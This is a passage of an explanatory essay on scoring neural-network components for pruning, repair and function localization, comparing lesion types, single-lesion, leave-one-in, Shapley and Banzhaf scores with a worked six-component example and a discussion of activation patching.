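# Which attribution score to use for pruning, repairing and localizing functions in neural networks

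## Lesions, and four ways to score a component

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights automatically until the network does well on examples, and no person decides what any one part will do. Component attribution is one way to find out afterwards. It scores each part of a network by how much that part contributes to a measurable ability, such as recognizing faces or adding numbers. Engineers use the scores to choose which parts to delete when a network is too large, to remove an unwanted behavior, or to repair a fault. Researchers use them to localize functions, which means finding where in the network an ability is located.

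Researchers usually score a part of a network by removing parts and observing the effect, much as physicians learned what a brain region does from patients who had lost it. In a network, the damage is exact and reversible, and a researcher can apply it to any combination of parts. The researcher can remove one part from the working network, switch off everything except one part, or average a part's effect over many combinations of removals. These scores can rank the same parts in opposite orders, so an engineer who picks the wrong score may delete the parts the network cannot do without.

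### Components

Here, a component is any part of a network that you can switch off as a unit. The smallest one in common use is the neuron, which outputs a single number. In image networks, a filter is a small pattern detector that runs over the whole picture. Transformers, the design behind current language models, consist of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a large bank of neurons that works on each position separately. Some language models also have experts, which are alternative versions of the MLP block. Only a few experts run on any given word.

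The number of components in a model depends on the unit chosen. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked with five language models of up to four billion weights. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components when the units were heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the units were neurons.

The choice of unit also limits what a score can mean. Neurons, heads and layers do not always correspond to single, interpretable computations, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simpler pieces. The pieces in its attention layers typically spread over several heads, and many had a recognizable job. A score for one head may therefore cover parts of several jobs. The definitions below work for any unit but do not correct for a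 poorly chosen one.

### What a lesion writes in

A lesion, often called an ablation or a knockout, switches off a component by overwriting its output. The researcher has to supply the replacement value because later components still need an input.

The simplest replacement value is zero. But zero has no special meaning for an activation (the output of a component on a given input), as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If a neuron's output is normally close to 5, then 0 is an unusual value, not a neutral one. A mean lesion substitutes the component's average activation over some set of inputs. A resample lesion substitutes its activation from another input, which the researcher can choose. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" while some of its activations come from "The Louvre is in". This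 changes the landmark but keeps what the two prompts share, such as being in English and about a location.

The newest of the common choices is an optimized constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the fixed value that keeps the lesioned network's outputs as close as possible to the intact network's. They start from the mean and improve on it by gradient descent.

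These lesions remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference mean and the current input's deviation from it. A zero lesion removes both, while a mean lesion removes only the deviation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with a network small enough for the right answer to be known. Its weights come from a short program rather than training, and at every position it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. A resample lesion therefore replaces the position information with identical information and has no effect, but a zero lesion removes the information and the network fails. Whether the connection is needed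 depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, and the choice of lesion value settles that implicitly.

Li and Janson add a second reason why the choice matters. Overwriting a component deletes what it carried about the current input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The rest of the network may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the effect of the deletion is evidence of the component's importance. They argue that the optimized constant does the least damage of any lesion that removes all information about the input. Any such lesion writes in either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and an average over constants cannot do better than the best of them. Any extra damage from another such lesion must therefore come from spoofing.

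The extra damage can be most of the total. Li and Janson lesioned the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the optimized constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a resample lesion and 33.0% as much as the mean. But the best constant for one component may change once other components are off, so a researcher who lesions many combinations has to either refit the constants each time or accept that they may no longer be optimal.

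In other experiments the choice of lesion has mattered much less. Li and Subramani lesioned whole sets of heads and MLP blocks with zeros and then with means, and the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. For sets of neurons the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had picked the set. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), lesions of the five heads most important for grade-school mathematics problems lowered a Llama model's score by 40.6 with zeros and by 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the variation between random samples of the problems. These results are compatible with Li and Janson's, because two kinds of lesion can identify the same sets as important and still give very different estimates of how important they are. Both tests also lesioned groups that researchers had already picked out as important.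 The choice still mattered in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), where strong gradient-based methods for finding important components lost much of their advantage when the test switched from activations from another input to zeros.

Even "set head 7 to zero" can mean two things. In each layer of GPT-2, a matrix mixes the outputs of all twelve heads before they leave the attention block. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared zeroing a head's output before this mixing, which is correct, with zeroing a slice of the same size after it. The second method is easier to program but removes part of every head's contribution. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang had found the faulty version in existing code.

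### The value function

Let N be the set of all n components and S any subset of it. Once the components, the lesion and the performance measure are fixed, the value function v(S) is the network's measured performance when only the components in S are working. So v(N) is the performance of the intact network, and v(∅) is the performance of the empty network, in which every component is lesioned.

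In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) set this up for image networks with up to 17,216 filters. Their lesion fixes a filter's output at its mean, and their measure can be accuracy, loss, or the gap in performance between groups of people. They do not retrain the network after a lesion, since doing so for every S would take far too much compute. The value function therefore describes how well the existing network performs with its remaining components. A smaller network made of those components might do better after more training.

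Choosing the measure takes as much care as choosing the lesion. Before any lesion, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's word-copying examples right and 0.0% of some simple additions. No lesion can push accuracy on the additions below zero, so removing any component appears to do no harm by that measure. The problem is milder near 100%, where a lesion can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang used the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which changes in both cases.

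Each of n components is either on or off, which makes 2^n possible sets. Six components have 64 sets, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43, and the 1,188 heads and MLP blocks of the largest model in Li and Subramani's study have a number of sets that is 358 digits long. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) gives every attention head a gate that is either 0 or 1, which makes it easy to switch between sets, but there are still too many to measure. Bushnaq and colleagues had the same problem with their weight pieces and tested a sample of combinations instead. Even a complete table of v would be of little use, because people want one number per component.

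In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. They found that each method combines three separate choices: how to remove something, which behavior to measure, and how to summarize the results. Scoring a component involves the same three choices. The lesion and the measure determine the value function v, and the score summarizes v. When two studies rank components differently, they may have used different summaries, but they may equally have used different value functions.

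### Four scores

Take a component i and a set S of other components that are working. The marginal contribution of i to S is the change in performance when i joins them:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

In a network with n components, each component has 2^(n−1) marginal contributions, one for each set of the other components. All four scores compared here are averages of these contributions, with different weights. Covert and colleagues give formulas for input features that apply unchanged to components.

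The single-lesion effect, also called leave-one-out, is the performance lost when i alone is removed from the intact network:

v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

The leave-one-in effect is the performance gained when i is switched on and everything else is off:

v({i}) − v(∅)

These scores each use just one of a component's marginal contributions, so they need only one lesioned network per component, plus one reference measurement.

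The other two scores come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. For the Shapley value, put all the components in a random order and switch them on one at a time, starting from the empty network. Note how much the performance changes when i's turn comes. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Sorting the orders by which components come before i gives a formula over sets, where |S| is the number of components in S and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size:

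(1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), summed over all S that do not contain i

For the Banzhaf value, flip a fair coin for each of the other components to decide whether it works, then switch i on and note the change. The Banzhaf value of i is the average over all outcomes of the coins:

(1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over the same sets

The Banzhaf value weights every set equally, while the Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight. Under the Shapley value, the empty set therefore counts as much as all the sets containing half of the other components combined.

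Both formulas run over an exponential number of sets, so researchers estimate them from a sample. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B from 1,000 random orders. This took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor.

### A network with six components

An invented network small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible. It has components A to F. It earns 60 points if at least one of A, B and C is working, and a second or third adds nothing. It earns 40 points if D and E are both working, and nothing for only one of them. F costs 10 points whenever it works. In symbols, with a bracket worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not:

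v(S) = 60 × [A, B or C is in S] + 40 × [D and E are both in S] − 10 × [F is in S]

The intact network earns 60 + 40 − 10 = 90 and the empty network earns 0.

Removing A from the intact network changes nothing, since B and C still provide the 60 points, so A's single-lesion effect is 0. Switching on A alone adds 60 points, so its leave-one-in effect is 60. In a random order, A adds 60 only if it comes before both B and C, which happens in one third of orders, so its Shapley value is 60/3 = 20. If coin flips decide which other components are on, A adds 60 only when B and C are both off, which has probability 1/4, so its Banzhaf value is 60/4 = 15. B and C have the same scores as A.

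Removing D from the intact network loses the 40 points, and switching it on alone adds nothing because E is off. In a random order, D adds 40 if it comes after E, which happens half the time. Under coin flips, D adds 40 if E is on, which also happens half the time. Both averages are 20, and E has the same scores as D. F subtracts 10 points whichever other components are on, so all four of its scores are −10.

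| Score | A, B, C (each) | D, E (each) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Banzhaf value | 15 | 20 | −10 |

The set formulas give the same answers, and they also show why the Shapley and Banzhaf values differ for A. There are 32 sets of the other five components, and A adds 60 points to the eight that contain neither B nor C. The Banzhaf value gives these eight sets 8/32 of the weight. The Shapley value gives them (1/6) × (1 + 3/5 + 3/10 + 1/10) = 1/3, because they are mostly small and it weights each small set more heavily than each medium-sized one. The six Shapley values add up to 90, which is the difference in points between the intact network and the empty one, while the six Banzhaf values add up to 75.

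Single-lesion effect ranks D and E as the most valuable components and A, B and C as worthless, and leave-one-in effect gives the reverse. Both measurements are correct, but single-lesion effect is measured with all the other components on, and leave-one-in effect with all of them off. The order reverses because A, B and C can substitute for each other, while D and E work only together. The two groups are tied on Shapley values, and D and E are slightly ahead on Banzhaf values.

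Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two structures as an OR gate and an AND gate. Corrupting one input of an OR gate in a working network has no effect, while restoring one input in a corrupted network is enough to bring the behavior back. With an AND gate, corrupting one input is enough to break the behavior, and restoring one input has no effect. Restoring a component is close to a leave-one-in test but gives the component more credit, because the restored activation comes from a healthy run and already includes the effects of every earlier component. In a true leave-one-in test, those earlier components are off.

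Both structures occur in real transformers. Some attention heads depend on an earlier head, and others are backups, which matter little in the intact network but more after another component is removed. Real backups tend to be imperfect, so the zeros for A, B and C are an extreme case. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the rest of the network made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so lesioning the original component alone had a smaller effect, but not zero.

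The example also contains interactions, which are differences between the effect of a joint lesion and the sum of the single-lesion effects. That sum can be too low or too high. Removing A, B and C together causes a 60-point drop, though their single-lesion effects sum to 0. Removing D and E together causes a 40-point drop, though theirs sum to 80.

All these numbers assume a particular lesion value. Suppose the table came from zero lesions and D's output were the same on every input, like the position information in Miller and colleagues' small network. A mean lesion would replace D's output with that same output, so D would effectively always be on. All four of D's scores would drop to 0, all four of E's would become 40, and the other components' scores would not change.

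People who compute such scores usually want to change a network, and their questions are mostly of four kinds. Which components, and how many, can they remove to make the network smaller before performance suffers? Which should they remove to eliminate one behavior and keep the others? If something is wrong with the network, as with the 10 points lost because of F, which component should they change? And how well will the network perform with several components off at the same time?

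## Why each score answers a different question

Each of these questions is about particular lesions. An engineer who wants to delete a tenth of a model's heads cares about networks with roughly a tenth of their heads missing, while someone who wants to know whether one head is safe to remove cares about a single lesioned network. This suggests that none of the four scores is best in general, and that each is the right summary of v for a certain collection of lesions. Game theorists use the same formulas to measure the power of voters, and some hold the same view. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) states that there is "no universal power or interaction index" and that the choice often depends on the problem.

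### When the choice makes no difference

A value function is additive if every component adds a fixed amount, whichever others are working:

v(S) = b₀ + Σ bᵢ, summed over the components i in S

Every marginal contribution of i then equals bᵢ. The four scores are all averages of marginal contributions, so they equal bᵢ too, as F's scores do in the six-component network. The scores can differ only for a component that interacts with others.

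The four scores can also agree when components interact. Suppose a network has four components and loses 10 points whenever exactly two of them are working. A component's marginal contribution is 0 if no others are working, −10 if one other is, +10 if two others are, and 0 if all three are. All four scores are 0 for every component, even though the components interact. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence that components don't interact.

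### Fitting an additive forecast

Even when v is not additive, a researcher can look for the additive forecast that comes closest to it. Write the forecast as u(S) = b₀ + Σ bᵢ, summed over the components in S. The researcher gives each set S a weight π(S), which reflects how much an error on that set matters, and then picks the constants that make the total weighted squared error as small as possible:

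Σ π(S) × [v(S) − u(S)]², summed over all sets S

The weighting π is the kernel. Covert and colleagues point out that LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, solves this problem for the features of an input (with an optional penalty that favors simpler forecasts). Without the penalty, four different kernels turn the fitted constants b₁ to bₙ into the four scores. Here s is the number of working components in S:

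| Score | Weight on a set with s of n components working |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 1 if s is n or n − 1, otherwise 0 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 1 if s is 0 or 1, otherwise 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 |
| Shapley value | (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)] |

The first two rows have short proofs. If only the intact network and the n networks with one component missing have nonzero weight, the forecast has n + 1 constants to fit n + 1 values, so it can match them all exactly. Its values for the intact network and for the network without i differ by bᵢ, so bᵢ must be the single-lesion effect. The same argument, starting from the empty network, gives the leave-one-in effect.

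The Banzhaf case is more interesting. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, studied the best linear approximation under equal weights, and its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give a short proof, which works as follows with a constant included. Let zᵢ(S) be +1/2 if i is working in S and −1/2 if it is off. Rewrite the forecast as a + Σ bⱼzⱼ(S), summed over all n components. This changes the constant but none of the scores. Three facts hold when you add up over all 2^n sets:

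- zᵢ adds up to 0, because i is on in exactly half of the sets.
- zᵢzⱼ adds up to 0 for two different components, because their signs match in half of the sets and differ in the other half.
- zᵢ² is always 1/4, so it adds up to 2^n/4 = 2^(n−2).

The squared error is smallest where its derivative with respect to each constant is zero. For bᵢ, this means that Σ zᵢ(S) × [v(S) − u(S)] = 0. Substitute the forecast for u(S), and the first two facts remove every term of it except the one with bᵢ:

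Σ zᵢ(S) × v(S) = 2^(n−2) × bᵢ

The left side is half the total of v over sets that contain i, minus half the total over sets that do not. Pairing each set that lacks i with the same set plus i turns this difference into half the sum of i's marginal contributions. Dividing by 2^(n−2) gives the plain average of those 2^(n−1) contributions, which is the Banzhaf value.

The Shapley kernel divides by zero for the empty and the intact network. Covert and colleagues treat these two weights as infinite, which forces the forecast to be exact for both networks. The constant b₀ must then be v(∅), and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅). With six components, the weight is 1/6 for a set with one or five working, 1/24 for two or four, and 1/36 for three. Charnes and colleagues derived the Shapley value from a weighted fit in 1988, according to Faigle and Grabisch (2016), *Least Square Approximations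 and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*.

For the six-component network, the fitted constant b₀ is 20 for single-lesion effects and Banzhaf values, and 0 for leave-one-in effects and Shapley values. This gives the following forecasts:

| Lesioned components | Actual performance | Single-lesion forecast | Leave-one-in forecast | Banzhaf forecast | Shapley forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 170 | 95 | 90 |
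| D | 50 | 50 | 170 | 75 | 70 |
| D and E | 50 | 10 | 170 | 55 | 50 |
| A and B | 90 | 90 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 90 | −10 | 50 | 30 |
| All except A | 60 | 20 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| Root-mean-square error over all 64 sets | | 26.5 | 52.9 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

The Banzhaf forecast has the smallest error over all 64 sets, as the proof guarantees, yet it is wrong in every row. The single-lesion forecast is exact for up to one lesion but misses by 60 points when A, B and C are all removed. The Shapley forecast is exact when a whole group is removed, either A, B and C or D and E, because the groups in this network do not interact with each other, so the Shapley values within each group add up to the group's contribution. It is 40 points too low when only A and B are removed.

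Solving a least-squares problem does little to recommend a score, though, because Faigle and Grabisch proved that every linear score (a fixed weighted sum of the values v(S)) solves one. Half of the proof is nearly trivial, since any score is the closest approximation to itself. Their framework even allows the least-squares problem to give some sets negative weights, which rewards errors on those sets. The least-squares result therefore supports a score only to the extent that its kernel resembles the lesions someone will make.

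### From one lesion to nearly all of them

The kernels are easier to compare if you think in terms of the lesion rate, the fraction of components that are off at once. Suppose each component other than i is off with probability q, independently of the rest. The expected marginal contribution of i is then

Mᵢ(q) = Σ (1 − q)^|S| × q^(n−1−|S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i

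In the six-component network, B and C are both off with probability q², so A's expected contribution is 60q². E is on with probability 1 − q, so D's expected contribution is 40(1 − q).

| Lesion rate q | A | D | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Single-lesion effect |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 36 | |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 30 | |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | Banzhaf value |
| 0.75 | 33.75 | 10 | |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | Leave-one-in effect |
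| Average over all q from 0 to 1 | 20 | 20 | Shapley value |

D ranks above A until the lesion rate reaches about 0.55, and below it after that. Single-lesion and leave-one-in effects give opposite rankings because they are the two ends of these curves.

The average of Mᵢ(q) over q is the Shapley value, which is i's average contribution when the components are added in random order. One way to get a random order is to add each component at a random time between 0 and 1. If i is added at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t, so i's expected contribution is Mᵢ(1 − t). Averaging over t therefore averages i's contribution over all random orders.

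The game theorist Guillermo Owen generalized this in the 1970s with the multilinear extension, a function f(x₁, ..., xₙ) that gives the expected performance when each component j works with its own probability xⱼ. The slope of f in the direction of xᵢ is component i's expected marginal contribution, so Mᵢ(q) is that slope when every probability is 1 − q. The Banzhaf value is the slope when every probability is 1/2, as Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*. The Shapley value is the average slope as all the probabilities rise together from 0 (the empty network) to 1 (the intact network).

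The same method works when backups are imperfect. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) applies Owen's formula to a game where each player succeeds with some probability and the group needs only one success. Suppose A, B and C each do their shared job correctly on 70% of inputs, independently. At lesion rate q, A's expected contribution is then 42 × (0.3 + 0.7q)². Its single-lesion effect rises from 0 to about 3.8, its leave-one-in effect falls from 60 to 42, and its Banzhaf and Shapley values are about 17.7 and 19.5. The order of A and D still reverses, now at a lesion rate of about 0.53.

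The lesion rate matters much more in larger networks. If you flip a coin to keep or remove each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, you will almost always keep between 60 and 84. A Banzhaf value for one of these heads therefore describes its effect when roughly half of the heads are missing, which may be of little use to an engineer who plans to remove five. Suppose an ability is worth 100 points and needs 12 particular components working together. Each of the 12 has a single-lesion effect of 100, since removing any one eliminates the ability. At a lesion rate of 5%, each component's expected contribution is still about 57. But its Banzhaf value is 100/2^11, or about 0.05, because the other 11 are almost never all on. Its Shapley value is 100/12, or about 8.3.

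Marichal and Mathonet show that if the least-squares fit weights each set by its probability when every component is independently off at lesion rate q, the fitted scores are exactly the Mᵢ(q). At q = 1/2 all sets are equally likely, which is the Banzhaf case. So every lesion rate strictly between 0 and 1 has its own best additive forecast. A researcher who expects random lesions of 10% of the components has no particular reason to use any of the four standard scores. In the example, the fitted scores at that rate are 0.6 for A and 36 for D.

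The Shapley value is the average of the scores that are best at each lesion rate, but a different score gives the most accurate forecasts when the lesion rate is unknown. Suppose a researcher draws q at random between 0 and 1, lesions the six-component network at that rate, repeats this a very large number of times, and fits one additive forecast to all the results. D and F get their Shapley values of 20 and −10, but A gets 18 instead of 20. The difference arises because the Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the intact and empty networks, which makes the forecast exact for those two but increases its errors elsewhere.

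### Weights as expectations

Weber describes the weights in these averages as expectations. In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979), a player imagines that a group of the others will form and invite the player to join. The player assigns a probability p(T) to each possible group T, and the player's value is the expected marginal contribution:

Σ p(T) × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], summed over all T that do not contain i

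Scores of this form are called probabilistic values. For voting games, where every group either wins or loses, Weber derived the formula from two requirements. First, a voter's value must be a weighted sum of the groups' outcomes, with fixed weights. Second, it must lie between 0 and 1, and must equal the voter's contribution whenever that contribution is the same no matter who else joins.

Covert and colleagues note that all four scores are probabilistic values. The single-lesion effect puts all the probability on the group of all other components, and the leave-one-in effect puts it all on the empty group. If someone plans to lesion component i, the probability p(T) can represent how likely they think it is that exactly the components in T will be working when i's state matters.

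Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked which scores remain if you give up the requirement that they add up to the total. They kept four others:

- The score is linear in v.
- Renaming the components does not change their scores.
- If adding components never hurts performance, no component has a negative score.
- If v is additive, each component's score is its fixed contribution.

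They call a score that meets all four requirements a semivalue. They proved that every semivalue that works for any number of players is an average of Mᵢ(q) over some probability distribution of q, and that different distributions give different semivalues. So anyone who accepts these requirements and wants one rule for networks of every size only has to choose how likely each lesion rate is. A network of fixed size allows more choices, because any nonnegative weights on the set sizes work once they are scaled properly. For example, a researcher who will remove exactly ten heads could average only over sets in which nine other heads are off.

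When the lesion rate is unknown, the choice of score still depends on whether all components share the same rate. Marichal and Mathonet consider both cases. If all components share one unknown probability of being on, and every value is equally likely, the average of the scores is the Shapley value. If each component has its own unknown probability, the average is the Banzhaf value. For A, averaging 60q² gives a Shapley value of 20. Multiplying 60 by the average chances that B and C are off gives a Banzhaf value of 60 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 15. The Shapley value is higher because a shared rate makes B and C more likely to be off together.

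Weber thought some of these scores were better than others. Under the Banzhaf value, every player expects to join when about half of the others are already in, but players who join one after another cannot all be in the middle. Weber proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores add up to 1 in every voting game that some group can win. He argued that dividing other semivalues by their total mixes expectations that cannot all be true.

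In one of Weber's examples, three large voters hold 40, 30 and 20 votes, a crowd of tiny voters shares another 10, and a motion needs 55. As more voters share those 10 votes, the large voters' combined share of the total Banzhaf value shrinks toward zero. If the largest voter then gives a tiny fraction of a vote to the crowd, each large voter's share instead approaches one third, so a voter can apparently gain power by giving up votes.

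This is a good reason not to turn Banzhaf values into percentages, but a weaker objection to using raw Banzhaf values or single-lesion effects. Measuring n single-lesion effects takes n separate experiments, and the results do not have to fit one account of the order in which components are added. Often only the ranking matters. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) argues that people who score training examples to find bad data need only the ranking, so the sum of the scores does not matter.

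### Lesions that someone chooses

The more serious problem is that engineers choose which components to lesion rather than picking them at random, and a score that is right on average can be badly wrong for the set they choose. A's Banzhaf value is 15, but A always contributes either 60 points or nothing. D's is 20, but D contributes either 40 points or nothing.

Choosing components by score makes this worse. Components that can substitute for each other tend to have similar scores, so an engineer who removes everything below a cutoff is likely to remove them together. In the example, a cutoff at a Banzhaf value of 18 removes A, B, C and F. The additive forecast for the remaining network, D and E, is 60 points, but the actual result is 40. Random lesions at a rate of one half turn off both B and C only a quarter of the time, while this cutoff always does. When both are off, A contributes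 60 points, four times its Banzhaf value. The lesion rate does not capture this change in which components are off together.

A more detailed kernel helps somewhat. Marichal and Mathonet's result allows each component its own probability of being off, so an engineer who expects to cut mostly from the late layers can build that into the kernel. But the components must still be off independently of each other, and lesions often come in blocks, as when deleting a whole layer switches off all its heads at once. The least-squares fit works for any kernel that gives weight to enough different sets, including one limited to whole-layer deletions and other realistic plans. With such a kernel, the scores are no longer simple averages of marginal contributions, and an additive forecast may still be poor for the one plan the engineer adopts.

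An engineer who already knows exactly which set of components to lesion doesn't need scores, because they can lesion that set and measure the performance directly. Matching the score to the lesion would put all of the weight on that one set, and a single value of v cannot determine n scores. Scores are useful earlier, when there are too many possible sets to try. For example, there are about 8 × 10^14 ways to remove ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

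Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues examined search for a set without scoring components first. One type looks for the smallest set that keeps performance above a chosen level when everything else is off. Another looks for a small set whose removal makes performance collapse. These are close to what people want to know when they prune a network or remove a behavior, and they account for interactions because the search evaluates v on whole sets. An exact search takes too many evaluations for large networks, so the methods use approximations, such as removing a few components at a time or letting components be partly on. Ranking components by score also approximates this search, and it can miss the best set. An engineer can catch the worst mistakes with little compute by using two or three scores to propose a couple of dozen sets and then measuring v for each.

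## The case for a single intervention: removing one component or keeping only one

A single-lesion or leave-one-in effect is a measured fact about one lesioned network, and it stays true whatever other lesions would do. For a large network, Shapley and Banzhaf values are estimates of an average over many lesioned networks, most of which nobody has run.

The single-lesion effect is the right score for finding single points of failure. In the earlier example, a 100-point ability needs 12 components working together. Each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.05, which ranks it below a component that reliably adds a tenth of a point. Ranking by single-lesion effect puts all 12 at the top, because removing any one of them loses the full 100 points.

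Leave-one-in has a narrower use. It identifies components that can perform a task on their own, which helps in finding the smallest network that still performs that task. In the six-component network, it shows that A, B and C can each provide the same 60 points alone.

Both scores also take little compute, since each needs only one lesioned network per component plus one reference run. For BERT, an older language model with 144 heads, that is 145 evaluations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that researchers lesioned those heads one at a time. The 1,000 random orders that Dixit and colleagues used for Mixtral's 256 experts could take up to 256,000 evaluations, while a full set of single-lesion effects would take 257. Single-lesion effects have sampling error only from the choice of test examples, while estimates from random orders also vary with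 the orders drawn.

Finding out where in the text a component matters takes more runs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that each combination of layer and position takes a full extra run. With twelve layers, a single 20-word prompt takes 240 runs.

### Noising and denoising

Language-model researchers often run these experiments with a pair of inputs. The clean input produces the behavior they are studying, and the corrupted input is a similar one that does not. Copying an activation from one run into the other is called activation patching, and it can go in two directions:

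- **Noising:** run the model on the clean input, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the behavior breaks, Heimersheim and Nanda call the activation necessary to maintain it.
- **Denoising:** run the model on the corrupted input, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the behavior returns, they call the activation sufficient to restore it.

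Noising is a single-lesion test with a resample lesion, so the match here is close. It is a narrower test than a zero lesion because it only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses the components that make the answer a country, since they are equally necessary for both prompts. For behaviors with no natural contrasting input, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade answers, offers zero lesions.

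Denoising matches leave-one-in only loosely, because the other components stay active. They run on the corrupted input and still perform every computation that the two inputs share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore treats recovery as an effect of replacement within the full model, which does not prove that the patched heads could perform the task alone.

A small circuit invented by Heimersheim and Nanda, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", shows how denoising credits a component with the work of earlier ones. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted input consists of random words. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects both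 words. Denoising the head does nothing, because the word in the position of "Peace" is still wrong. In a true leave-one-in test, both would score zero, because the neuron would lack the head's signal, and that signal would have no effect without the neuron.

Patching and lesioning can disagree even when the components do not interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) studies a model that decides by the sign of a sum. Patching a component changes the sum by the difference between its outputs on the two inputs. A zero lesion changes the sum by the component's output on the current input, which can be large when that difference is small, or small when it is large.

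In the smallest version of Khemais's example, two components each output 1 on input X and −1/2 on input Y. The sums are 2 and −1, so the model makes opposite decisions. Patching either component, by copying its output from X into the run on Y, raises the sum from −1 to 1/2 and flips the decision. Lesioning either one, by replacing its output with zero, raises the sum only to −1/2 and leaves the decision unchanged. A researcher would therefore call each component decisive after seeing only the patching results, but dispensable after seeing only the lesioning results. Much of this contrast comes from using the decision as the measure. Each patch changes the sum by 1.5 and each lesion changes it by 0.5, so a researcher who measured the sum would not conclude from either method that the components do nothing.

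### AND, OR and ADDER gates

When components do interact, the direction of the test determines which of them it detects, as with the AND and OR gates in the six-component network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* with three tiny transformers in which only the two attention heads affect the output. Each head outputs a fixed number, and the network's output is a function of their sum, x. In the AND and OR versions, both heads output 1. In the ADDER version, they output 1 and 1.5. Lesioning a head sets its output to zero.

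| Gate | Output | Both heads on | Only head 1 on | Only head 2 on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

When both heads of the AND gate are on, switching off either one lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and the output from 1 to 0, so noising detects both heads. When both are off, switching on either one raises the sum to 1, but the output stays at 0, so denoising detects neither.

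In the OR gate, switching off one head lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so noising detects neither head. When both heads start off, switching on either one raises the output to 1, so denoising detects both. In the ADDER gate, both methods give head 1 an effect of 1 and head 2 an effect of 1.5.

The gates in a trained network aren't labeled, so Chen and colleagues identify them by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They use each method to search for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is responsible for one behavior. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections. Otherwise, the longer list will include ADDER connections that the shorter list had no room for, and these will get the wrong label.

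They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The first is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the second is to pick a plausible end year for a war, and the third is to choose a pronoun that agrees with its noun. They used three existing search methods: ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time; EAP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection; and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep by gradient descent.

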